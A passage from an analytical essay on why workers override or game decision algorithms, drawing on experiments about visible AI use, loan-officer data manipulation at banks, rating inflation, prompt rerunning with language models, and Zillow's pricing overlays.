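The last two rows weight these beliefs by the chance of being right, which is 39% for overriding and 61% for following. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise low-skill workers would always choose the better one:

0.39 × 90/(90 + 60*x*) + 0.61 × 10/(10 + 40*x*) = 0.61 × 90/(190 − 40*x*) + 0.39 × 10/(110 − 60*x*)

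The solution is *x* ≈ 0.776. Overriding the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than following it, but the manager gives more credit for correctly overriding it than for correctly following it, and is less harsh about wrongly overriding it than about wrongly following it.

Low-skill workers thus override the algorithm in about 78% of the cases where they disagree with it, and their accuracy is 62% instead of 70%. Average accuracy across all workers is 76% instead of 80%. The algorithm still improves the firm's accuracy, but by only 1.1 percentage points instead of 5.

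The manager could not identify the low-skill workers by counting overrides, because low-skill and high-skill workers override the algorithm at similar rates. Low-skill workers disagree with it more often, so they override it slightly more, in 36 of every 100 forecasts compared with 34 for high-skill workers.

Real workers don't choose at random in 78% of cases, but Weitzner points out that the result is essentially the same if workers' confidence varies and they override whenever it is high enough. The argument also applies when the forecast is a number. The distance between the worker's number and the algorithm's is then the sign of skill, because a worker with better information can more safely move far from the algorithm's number.

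### Better and worse algorithms

A less accurate algorithm is easier to overrule. The next table keeps the workers as they were and changes only the algorithm.

| Accuracy of the algorithm | Share of disagreements in which low-skill workers override | Average accuracy if workers used it efficiently | Average accuracy in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 89% | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
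| 80% | 55% | 85.0% | 79.5% |

When the algorithm is right 65% of the time, a low-skill worker who disagrees with it is right 45% of the time. When the algorithm is right 80% of the time, the worker is right in only 27% of disagreements, so an override is more likely to end in an embarrassing mistake.

Weitzner also describes an indirect effect. High-skill workers disagree more often with a weaker algorithm, so overriding it becomes a better sign of skill. But the manager forms the beliefs in the earlier table after seeing the outcome, and for a given *x* they don't depend on the algorithm's accuracy. In the model's equations, the whole change therefore comes from the worker's chance of being right. The indirect effect could matter for a manager who judges the override before seeing the outcome.

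As the algorithm's accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, low-skill workers overrule it less often, but each override throws away a better prediction, so the total loss from overrides grows from 2.2 percentage points to 5.5. With the 80% algorithm, the firm would do slightly better using the algorithm alone. Weitzner gives another example, in which low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers then override in nearly every disagreement, and average accuracy is 58.5%, below the algorithm's own 60%. A firm in that position might stop hiring people for the task or, if it still needs them, decide that the algorithm isn't worth buying.

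Weitzner cites a study in which radiologists were less likely to follow an AI prediction when they thought it was uncertain. This fits the model, but a sensible radiologist with no interest in reputation would do the same.

### What the model takes for granted

The assumption that workers know their own skill matters most, because without it the prediction can reverse. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who worry about their reputation and don't know how able they are copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Suppose the workers in the example above can't tell whether their opinions are right 60% or 90% of the time, so they can count only on the average of 75%. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, they do best to always follow it, and the firm loses the better information that half of them have.

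Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, worked out that people who care about their reputation tend to herd unless they know enough about the quality of their own information. If they do know enough, some of the less able contradict earlier decisions when they shouldn't.

Overruling the algorithm strategically may require only modest self-knowledge. Suppose half the people are able and have information that is right 90% of the time, while the rest have information that is right half the time. The first person to decide is then right 70% of the time, like the algorithm in the main example. The next person has had a private hint, promising or unpromising, about their own ability. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, this person copies the first decision unless a promising hint puts their chance of being able above about 60%. An experienced analyst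 could plausibly be that sure, while a new employee might not be. An analyst who is sure but mistaken will also override the algorithm, but as an honest error rather than a strategic correction.

Weitzner's model also assumes that the manager always learns the outcome. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so a loan officer who overrides the algorithm to refuse someone may never be proved wrong. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, studies a similar situation, in which an appeal shows whether a judge interpreted the law correctly, but the probability of an appeal depends on what the judge decided. A worker in this position can choose the decision that nobody is likely to check.

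The result also weakens when outcomes arrive too often, because a manager who sees hundreds of forecasts from the same person soon learns how good that person is, and a few showy overrides will not change the impression. Weitzner therefore suggests applying the model to important, infrequent decisions, such as cash-flow projections and investments. It is less useful for explaining why supermarket and factory planners change thousands of forecasts a year.

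Finally, the manager has to see the algorithm's prediction. Otherwise the manager could not tell who had overridden it, and workers would have no reason to show off by doing so. Weitzner doubts that firms can keep the prediction hidden from managers. The people who build the algorithm need to see what it predicts, and a manager who has promised not to look may be tempted to use the predictions to assess the staff. Hiding them would also remove the record an auditor needs, though keeping that record can change how people behave.

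Other remedies have drawbacks too. The firm could collect the worker's forecast before showing the algorithm's. Workers would report their opinions honestly, but the manager would not know whose opinions to trust. In the main example, the manager would always follow the worker's forecast and be right 75% of the time, slightly less than the 76% in equilibrium. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the concern for reputation, but it might attract mainly low-skill applicants, and high-skill workers could still leave for a better offer.

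### What freelancers did when an evaluator could see their AI use

The model depends on people thinking less of those who follow a computer, and there is some evidence that they do. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations. But this doesn't show that workers change their behavior in response. Records from real firms can rarely show whether they do, because when the visibility of AI use changes, other things tend to change too.

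In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) ran an experiment on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US-based freelancers with experience in data annotation or related work. Each was paid $10 to spend about 30 minutes sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After choosing a category, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

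The workers also had a reason to care what an evaluator thought of them. An HR specialist would score everyone, and 30% would get an offer to do the job again at twice the pay. Almog assigned workers at random to one of three conditions and told them exactly what the specialist would see:

- **Private:** only the worker's final accuracy.
- **Public:** final accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
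- **Public with information:** the same two figures, plus an assurance to the specialist that all the workers had a strong record on Upwork.

In every condition, workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they came back to do the same task with the same kind of AI help. A worker who took this literally had no reason to use the AI less when the specialist could see their AI use. The results below combine the two public conditions, which hardly differed.

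| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Chance could explain the small difference in first answers, but not the differences in switching or final accuracy. Workers in the public conditions spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, without improving it.

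Workers who were being watched also didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog took the private group's data and randomly cancelled 14% of the switches, to match the lower rate in the public conditions. The average improvement from seeing the AI's recommendations fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the 20.3 in the public conditions. Workers who held back because someone was watching therefore did about as badly as if they had rejected extra recommendations at random.

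Workers' concern for their image explains only part of why they underused AI in this experiment. Accepting every recommendation would have produced a score of about 85%, but workers whose AI use was private averaged 79.1%, 5.9 points lower. Making AI use visible lowered the average by another 2.7 points, roughly a third of the total shortfall. Overconfidence or algorithm aversion could account for much of the rest.

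Almog had expected the assurance about workers' records to reduce the effect, but switching fell by 4.6 points with the assurance and 4.0 without it, a difference that chance could explain. If workers were overriding the AI only to prove their general quality, they should have been less anxious when the evaluator already believed in it. In a questionnaire, workers often said that the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. A good record on Upwork also doesn't prove skill at identifying blurred animals, so the result doesn't rule out Weitzner's explanation.

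To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality for their public feedback to emphasize. In the public conditions, where workers had learned that the feedback would also report their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% in the private condition. This fits Weitzner's account, in which skilled workers override because they have good reason to trust their own opinion. But the instructions had reminded workers in the public conditions that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which may have steered their answers. The reminder came after they had finished the images, so it cannot have affected how often they switched.

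### The same workers as evaluators

The workers' fears matched how they themselves judged other people. Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the public conditions to score 20 profiles of others, each showing accuracy and AI use in the first job. A high score made a pairing with that person more likely, and evaluators earned more if their partner did well in the second job, so they had a financial reason to look only for future accuracy.

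On average, one extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and one extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of them.

Some penalty for switching might be reasonable, because if two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched more often probably had more wrong answers to begin with. But the second job also came with AI help, and a worker willing to accept good advice should do well at it. Fellow workers gave these scores, and a trained manager might judge AI use differently.

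### Image without money

In the Upwork job, a worker who looked bad could miss out on a second contract. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an earlier study in which looking bad did not affect pay. In that study, 220 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, did the same image task. They could win a $5 bonus, which depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

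All the participants had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won. Half of them knew in advance that the researcher would also review their AI use and compare it with the average. They switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, who switched in 44% of rounds. Their accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the others. By Almog's rough calculation, they had given up recommendations that were right 85% of the time for answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time.

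People therefore accepted a lower chance of a bonus to look better to a stranger for a minute or two. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group. Weitzner's workers care about their image because it affects their pay, so a guaranteed wage would stop them caring about it, but it would not have helped here. The departmental roles in the forecasting experiment described earlier similarly biased forecasts even without a reward.

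The effect in the Prolific study came mainly from non-white participants, while white participants showed no response. Almog presents this result as exploratory, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups, so the difference in the Prolific study may have been due to chance.

### How far the experiments carry over

Both experiments were short, and participants did not know their evaluators. In a long-term job, a manager has more evidence about a worker's ability, so each use of AI should matter less. But the stakes are also higher, and employers rarely promise to judge people on accuracy alone, so Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary workplaces. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

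Resisting the AI's advice also hurt accuracy more in this task than it usually would. The AI was right 85% of the time, the Upwork workers' first answers were right 55% of the time, and no worker was more accurate alone than the AI. Where people know something the AI doesn't, or accept its mistakes too readily, the same pressure to look independent could improve decisions.

This feature of the task also limits what the experiment shows about Weitzner's model. The model applies only if some workers are better than the algorithm, because the others imitate them. Nobody on Upwork was better, yet people still held back from relying on it. They may have believed in general that relying on a machine looks weak. If so, the behavior could continue even after AI systems outperform everyone who checks them.

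The AI in both experiments was an image classifier that gave one recommendation at a time, so an employer could easily count how often people followed it. Reliance on a chatbot is harder to measure, and workers who worry about their image can hide their use instead of reducing it. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported how much they used AI.

### When using AI looks good

Visible AI use could also push people in the other direction, toward keeping their own answers. In a simple model in Almog's paper, a worker whose AI use is private should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is lower than the AI's accuracy. With an 85% accurate AI, they should switch when they are less than 85% sure. If evaluators penalize AI use, the worker subtracts the penalty from that threshold. A worker who expected the penalty that the Upwork evaluators applied,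 0.36 points of accuracy for each point of AI use, would switch only when less than 49% sure.

If evaluators reward AI use, the worker adds the reward to the AI's accuracy instead. A reward worth 10 percentage points of accuracy raises the threshold for overruling the AI to 95%, so a worker who is 90% sure of an answer replaces it with the AI's, which is 85% likely to be right. Accuracy falls again because the worker is trying to please the evaluator.

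A reversal is most likely where managers see heavy AI use as a sign of adaptability or technical skill. Some firms now reward heavy use directly. Opinions may have shifted since Almog ran the Upwork experiment in July 2025, and they probably differ between occupations.

Managers may also be able to remove the stigma without rewarding AI use for its own sake. Almog points to a study of child protection workers who decided which reported families an investigator should visit. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm in team meetings, and they received training on what they knew that the algorithm didn't. The algorithm used only the family's background, while the workers also had the details of the call. The workers and the algorithm did better together. Almog suggests that the open encouragement may have made the tool less embarrassing to use, though the training alone could have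 produced the improvement.

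## Can staff get the answer they want by changing what the model is told?

Staff can often get the answer they want by changing a model's inputs, even where their employer forbids them to override its output. Someone still has to enter information such as a loan applicant's income or debts, and that person may have a stake in the answer. The best evidence comes from studies of bank lending between about 2004 and 2013. The models in these studies were scoring formulas, which are older and simpler than current AI.

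### A bank where nobody could overrule the score

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analyzes 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. The bank assessed them using only hard information, meaning facts that staff can record as numbers and in principle check, such as income, age and repayment history. It did not use loan officers' impressions of applicants, which economists call soft information. Some economists had recommended hard information because it seemed to leave loan officers less room to serve their own interests.

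The officer typed in the applicant's details, and a formula returned a rating from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest). The system rejected every applicant with a rating worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues call each request a scoring trial. Officers averaged 1.83 trials per application, and one application had 69.

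Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms. Defaults did not reduce the bonus. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so the officer's main incentive was to get the applicant past the cut-off.

The table follows one application for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009, when applicants needed a rating of 11 or better.

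| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The last change is hard to explain as a corrected typing error. The officer had just replaced €10,000 with €19,000, and went back to €10,000 within a minute of seeing the application fail. The bank's official records kept only the final trial, with debts of €10,000 and an acceptable rating. Berg and colleagues could see the other four trials because one risk-management system had archived them, and loan officers generally didn't know about the archive.

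### What happened at the cut-off

Berg and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold, to test whether the cut-off caused the extra trials. Applicants first rated 11 are only slightly safer than those first rated 12, so without a cut-off between them, officers should revise their details about equally often. With the cut-off at 11, only the applicants rated 12, of these two groups, need a better rating to get a loan. The method estimates the trend in trials on each side of the cut-off and checks for a jump there.

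The bank also tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 because it was worried about the economy, but it left the formula and the officers' sales targets unchanged.

| First rating | Average trials with the cut-off at 14 | Average trials with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The jump in trials moved with the cut-off, from between ratings 14 and 15 before 2009 to between 11 and 12 afterwards. If applicants rated 12 simply had more complicated finances, officers would have needed extra trials for them in both periods. After controlling for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues still found roughly 30% more trials for applications that failed the first time.

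The comparison would be unreliable if officers had already adjusted their first entries to pass. First ratings would then cluster just inside the cut-off, but Berg and colleagues found no sign of this. Auditors can also look for this pattern.

### Honest corrections or manipulation?

Officers may also have an honest reason to recheck a rejected application, since the applicant may have forgotten to list a second income. Default rates help distinguish honest corrections from changes made to get a loan approved. If officers were only fixing mistakes, loans with many trials should default about as often as other loans with the same final rating.

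Loans rated at the cut-off defaulted more often when officers had run more trials. When the cut-off was 14, 7.1% of loans with a final rating of 14 and one or two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 12.1% of those with three or more. When the cut-off was 11, the figures for loans rated 11 were 7.8% and 10.1%. At better ratings, where officers did not need to get an applicant past the cut-off, extra trials made no clear difference to default rates.

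Other details point to manipulation. An applicant's first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the later entries seem to have added little real information. Default rates were higher when officers made the trials in quick succession, and when they entered lower figures for the applicant's debts or living costs. Officers needed documents to support extra income or assets, but they could lower debts by leaving some out. The bank later checked a random sample of files, but checking a file's documents may not reveal a debt that nobody mentioned.

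These results don't show which re-entries were dishonest, and counting trials may miss some manipulation. Loans handled by officers who had used the system more defaulted more often, even for the same number of trials. Berg and colleagues suggest that experience helped these officers reach the rating they wanted in fewer trials.

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers manipulated more toward the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that a bank using hard information must either fix its incentives or have reliable ways to detect false entries.

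Australia's aged-care system now puts staff in a similar position, though without a known bonus for a particular answer. In November 2025, human assessors lost the power to override the algorithm that classifies older people's home-care needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* and Egan's (2026) *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* report that the minister, Sam Rae, says the system contains no AI and relies on what assessors document. An assessor who expects the wrong result could therefore be tempted to change the answers. No published study appears to have tested whether assessors do this. Changing answers only to help a client would not be a strategic correction, but it would make the records just as unreliable.

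The government plans to restore some human judgment. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the system's administration unreasonable and that the government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

### How pay changes the ratings people give

Berg's bank paid all its loan officers by volume, so its records cannot show what the same people would have done under another scheme. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with experienced loan officers from Indian banks, who reviewed real applications for small-business loans. The bank that supplied the files already knew how the loans had turned out. The analysis covers 14,369 decisions by 206 people, and the researchers assigned the pay schemes at random:

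- **Low-powered pay:** 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for declining an application, and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted.
- **High-powered pay:** a reward for approving a good loan and a penalty for approving a bad one.
- **Volume pay:** a reward for every approval, whatever happened to the loan.

Compared with low-powered pay, high-powered pay raised profit per approved loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size. Volume pay lowered it by up to 5%.

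The officers also scored each applicant's credit risk on 15 criteria, for a total between 0 and 100, with higher scores for safer applicants. The scores did not affect the officers' pay, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would never review the scores. But under volume pay, officers inflated the scores by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loan's quality.

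The officers gained nothing from a higher score, so deliberate lying is not the most obvious explanation. They may have persuaded themselves that a loan they wanted to approve was safe, or wanted the score to match their decision. Cole and colleagues interpret the result as a change in how officers perceived risk. A bank that relied on such scores could end up with worse loans that looked safer on paper. If it fed the scores into a model, the inputs would be biased even though nobody had knowingly entered a false figure.

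Delaying the bonus by three months reduced the harm from volume pay. But it also weakened the benefits of high-powered pay, and measures of officers' effort in checking applications fell by 5% to 14%.

### When a default model stops predicting

Pay can also undermine a model when all the figures entered are true. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014; figures here are from the 2017 revision) studied a pilot at a large American bank. In 2005 the bank cut the fixed salaries of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division by 20% and added a bonus. Half the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, and a quarter each on the number of loans and the speed of decisions. The bank hoped officers would look for new customers.

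The officers did not receive significantly more applications, but they made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They approved more than the customer had requested in 17.4% of approvals, compared with about 3.5% for officers on fixed salaries. The default rate on their loans was 5.2%, compared with 4.2% for the control group, a relative increase of 24%. With further controls, the estimated increase was 1.2 percentage points, or about 28%.

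The borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers had stopped acting on unfavorable soft information, such as doubts raised in an interview, though the researchers could not observe this information directly. The bank assigned officers to the pilot according to which of two personnel computer systems held their records, not at random. But the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans before the pilot, so pay is the most likely cause of the difference.

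Agarwal and Ben-David then fitted a model to data from 2004 and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 2005. The model worked for loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but its predictions were unrelated to actual defaults on loans made by officers in the pilot.

One possible reason is that the model had depended on the officers' judgment without measuring it. Suppose that 100 applicants look equally safe on paper, but interviews reveal serious problems with 10 of them. If officers reject those 10, a model trained on the resulting loans learns how often the other 90 default. If officers then start approving all 100, the group is riskier than the model predicts, even though the figures on paper look the same. Loan size also mattered, because the predictions failed mainly for unusually large loans, which were outside the range of the training data. Both problems could affect a current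 AI model trained on past decisions.

The bank had planned to extend the scheme to all its loan officers in 2006. Its risk managers noticed the higher defaults, and it returned everyone to fixed salaries instead.

### A second reviewer who expects inflation

An employer can have a second person check what the first one enters, but the first person may respond by exaggerating more. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A formula produced an initial rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), based on the client's financial records and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as management quality. The officer could then override that rating by filing a report with a reason.

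A credit officer had to approve about three-quarters of the ratings and could change them. Loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while credit officers' did not. When a rating needed approval, loan officers proposed one that was about 0.2 notches higher on average, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch.

Credit officers expected some inflation and partly reversed it. For each notch that a loan officer's judgment had added, they took off about 0.12 notches on average. They were more likely to reverse an override than a generous answer to one of the seven questions. Experienced loan officers, who had apparently learned which changes credit officers were less likely to reverse, tended to inflate the answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

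The evidence that the approval rule caused the inflation is weaker than the evidence from Berg's moving cut-off. Most of the six banks required approval for nearly all ratings or almost none, so other differences between the banks could have contributed. In the one bank with many ratings of both kinds, the effect was smaller, and chance could explain it once the researchers controlled for the loan officers' experience and gender.

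This kind of second-guessing can harm people who report honestly. Suppose two loan officers each have a client who deserves a 6. One reports 6 and the other reports 7. The credit officer knows that half of all loan officers add a notch, but not which half, so he takes half a notch off every report. He then treats the honest officer's client as a 5.5 and the other officer's client as a 6.5, although the two clients are equally safe.

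The honest officer now has a reason to exaggerate too, just to get the client a fair rating. As more officers do this, the credit officer has to discount reports more heavily. As at PharmaCo, a reluctance to lie may limit the exaggeration, and so may the risk of getting caught. If everyone exaggerated by the same known amount, the credit officer could subtract it and lose no information, but some people exaggerate more than others, which makes the ratings unfair.

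The Swiss data suggest that this may happen. Credit officers reversed upgrades by loan officers who upgraded clients often at almost the same rate as upgrades by those who did so less often. Yet many upgrades seem to have contained real information. At the two banks with default records, clients whom loan officers had upgraded were less likely to default than others with similar financial scores, even when the rating needed approval. The credit officers' corrections did not help predict default. These results rest on only 161 defaults, so they are not strong evidence that the second check was useless.

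### Rewording, rerunning and leaving things out

A large language model gives its users more ways to influence the answer than a scoring formula does. Suppose a manager wants to hire a particular supplier and has to submit an AI risk assessment. Without faking any documents, the manager could upload the supplier's good references and leave out an unfavorable audit, much as loan officers could leave out debts.

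The manager could also reword the prompt. "Explain why this supplier is a sound choice" invites a more favorable answer than "List the main risks of using this supplier". *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, notes that even slight rewording can change a model's output and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts.

This variation allows a third method, running the same prompt until a suitable answer appears. The loan officer had to change a figure to get a new rating from a fixed formula, but someone using a language model may not need to change anything. An auditor who checks the inputs would then find nothing false.

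If each run has an independent probability *p* of giving the answer the user wants, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the model recommends the supplier in 20% of runs. A manager who runs the prompt five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation they can submit. If the firm required five runs and followed the majority, the chance of a recommendation would be 6%. Repetition helps most in borderline cases, as at the bank. If the model recommends the supplier in one run out of 1,000, five attempts raise the chance to only about 0.5%.

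How much answers vary depends on the model and the task. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) ran the same prompt, which asked for statistical models of people's choices, five times on each of several language models. The quality of the proposals varied between runs, but the ranking of the language models stayed broadly stable.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much someone could change a study's findings by choosing among models and prompts. They repeated 37 tasks from published social science studies in which a language model sorts texts into categories, for example by political position. Researchers then use the labels to test whether two groups differ. With 18 models and a few reworded prompts, at least one combination produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. When there was a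 real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%.

An employee could use the same method to show that customer complaints had become less angry since a new manager arrived. But Baumann and colleagues tested statistical conclusions drawn from many labels. Those conclusions can change when a result is close to the threshold for significance, so the percentages do not apply to a single hiring or lending decision. Wrong conclusions were also less likely with more capable models, and the best current models are more capable than those in the study.

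The study shows that people could manipulate results this way, but it doesn't show how often they do. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether employees select documents, reword prompts or rerun a language model for their own benefit. The bank evidence makes it plausible that they do, because the loan officers had a similar motive and used a less flexible system. But people also rerun prompts for honest reasons, such as an unclear question or a missing document. If the firm keeps only the answer the employee submits, that answer will look like the baseline.

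## What happens when management itself wants the output changed?

Managers who want different outputs from a model can order an overlay, which shifts many outputs by rule, rather than persuade reviewers to edit them one at a time. An overlay can also leave reviewers unable to change the result. In a well-documented case, the American property website Zillow raised the offers made by Zillow Offers, its business of buying, renovating and reselling homes, above the prices its models and staff had produced. It closed the business in November 2021 with heavy losses.

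Much of the public detail about the overlays comes from shareholders who sued Zillow. The lead plaintiff's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (Jaeger, 2022) relies on press reports and five anonymous former employees. Zillow doesn't dispute that it made pricing adjustments outside its algorithm, but it disputes the alleged reasons. No trial tested the employees' accounts.

### How Zillow built an offer

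Zillow usually started with the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value. Pricing analysts adjusted that figure, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then made an initial offer at the price it expected to get on resale. If the owner was interested, an inspector listed the necessary repairs, and Zillow subtracted their cost to reach a final offer.

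In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer for some homes. In June it rebuilt the Zestimate around a neural network. This made the system closer to current AI than the scoring formulas in the bank studies were, although it still produced a single number.

Zillow planned to earn money from fees, not from reselling homes at a large profit. It aimed to keep its gain or loss on each home within 2%. Such thin margins would be profitable only at a large scale. When co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month within five years.

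In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 1,856 homes, or about 620 a month. House prices were rising faster than its models had predicted, so its offers were too low to attract enough sellers. The homes it resold returned 549 basis points before interest, well above the intended range. It was also falling behind Opendoor, its largest rival. A senior executive told a meeting, "This is code red," according to a Wall Street Journal report that Jaeger quotes.

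### Project Ketchup

That spring, management started Project Ketchup (a pun on "catch up") to buy homes faster.

A former data scientist told the investors' lawyers that Zillow applied its first "gross pricing overlay" around the end of May, raising offers by about 400 basis points on average. The data scientist believed the overlays added 700 to 800 basis points in total by the end of July. On a home the analysts had priced at $400,000, that would add $16,000 at first and $28,000 to $32,000 later.

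A former pricing analyst recalled that after they priced a home, the spreadsheet added an amount they could not change. One home went from $800,000 to $875,000. The analyst said these additions began in March, on about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of the overlays could add as much as 7%. The two accounts don't fully match, and the analyst's figures come from one person's memory.

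Zillow could also raise a final offer by subtracting less for repairs. A former renovation manager said average repair spending fell from $8,000–$10,000 per home to about $4,500, and another said Zillow often waived some or all of the deduction. This resembles the loan officers leaving out an applicant's debts, because a smaller deduction raises the offer without changing the estimate of the home's value. Cutting repairs can be a real saving, though, if the home still sells. The former employees said Zillow also cut what it paid contractors, and unrenovated homes piled up because many contractors then refused its jobs.

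Purchases rose to 3,805 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, or about 3,200 a month. A higher offer persuades more people to sell, so an overlay on a price differs from the game Mello calls enforcing, in which a manager makes a forecast match a target. A more optimistic forecast doesn't by itself bring in any sales.

### An honest mistake or a deliberate overpayment?

On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on fourth-quarter purchases. Its share price fell 32% over two days (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

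Zillow said at the time that it could not predict house prices accurately enough to run the business safely. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its June 2026 request for a Supreme Court hearing, adds that the company had adjusted its prices to avoid offering sellers too little in a fast-rising market, and that those adjustments overshot when price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021.

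| | Zillow's account | Investors' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Why Zillow raised its offers | To keep up with rising house prices | To meet purchase goals and catch Opendoor |
| Why it lost money | The market cooled and the adjustments overshot | The overlays made it overpay, and a backlog of repairs delayed sales |
| What it told shareholders | Enough for them to work out that it used overlays | That better models and strong demand explained the growth |

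Zillow's first-quarter results support its account up to a point. With a return of 549 basis points, it could have paid roughly 350 basis points more for its homes and still been at the top of its intended range. The alleged first overlay of 400 basis points would have left a return of about 150, within that range. Overlays totaling 700 to 800 basis points would have meant a loss of roughly 150 to 250, near or beyond the bottom of the range, even if prices had kept rising at the same pace.

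This comparison is rough. Zillow had bought many of those homes months earlier, and by June it may have expected prices to rise even faster, which would justify a larger overlay. But if the data scientist's figures are right, the full amount is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

The former employees' accounts contain evidence for both sides. The pricing analyst believed that the add-ons reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, but couldn't give a specific basis for this. When analysts complained that the amounts were too high, the team insisted the system was working correctly. The data scientist recalled managers announcing that they would raise offers "aggressively" to keep up with the market and that the company had a greater appetite for risk. Keeping up with the market requires estimating prices, while accepting more risk is a strategic decision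 that a better estimate couldn't justify.

The timing doesn't settle the overlay's purpose either. By around August, Zillow was on course to meet its annual purchase goal, but the data scientist did not think the company removed the overlay. Managers could have stopped paying extra at that point if they only wanted volume, and they should have cut the overlay as the market cooled if they only wanted accuracy. Perhaps nobody with the authority to change it was reviewing it closely enough.

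The losses don't show the motive either. Zillow disclosed in November that it had overpaid by 5% to 7% on average, and a judge later noted that this was about the size of the overlays. But suppose Zillow adds $28,000 to a $400,000 offer because it sincerely expects prices to rise 7%, and they don't rise at all. It loses the same $28,000 as a company that never expected a rise and paid extra to win the sale.

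Zillow's overlays most plausibly combined an honest correction with an extra amount meant to win market share. If the models were 3% too low and the overlay was 7%, for example, three points corrected the estimate and four paid for extra sales. Companies often accept losses to gain customers, so the four points could be a legitimate choice. But combining them with the correction makes it harder to see how much of the overlay to remove when prices stop rising. Zillow could have recorded the two parts separately.

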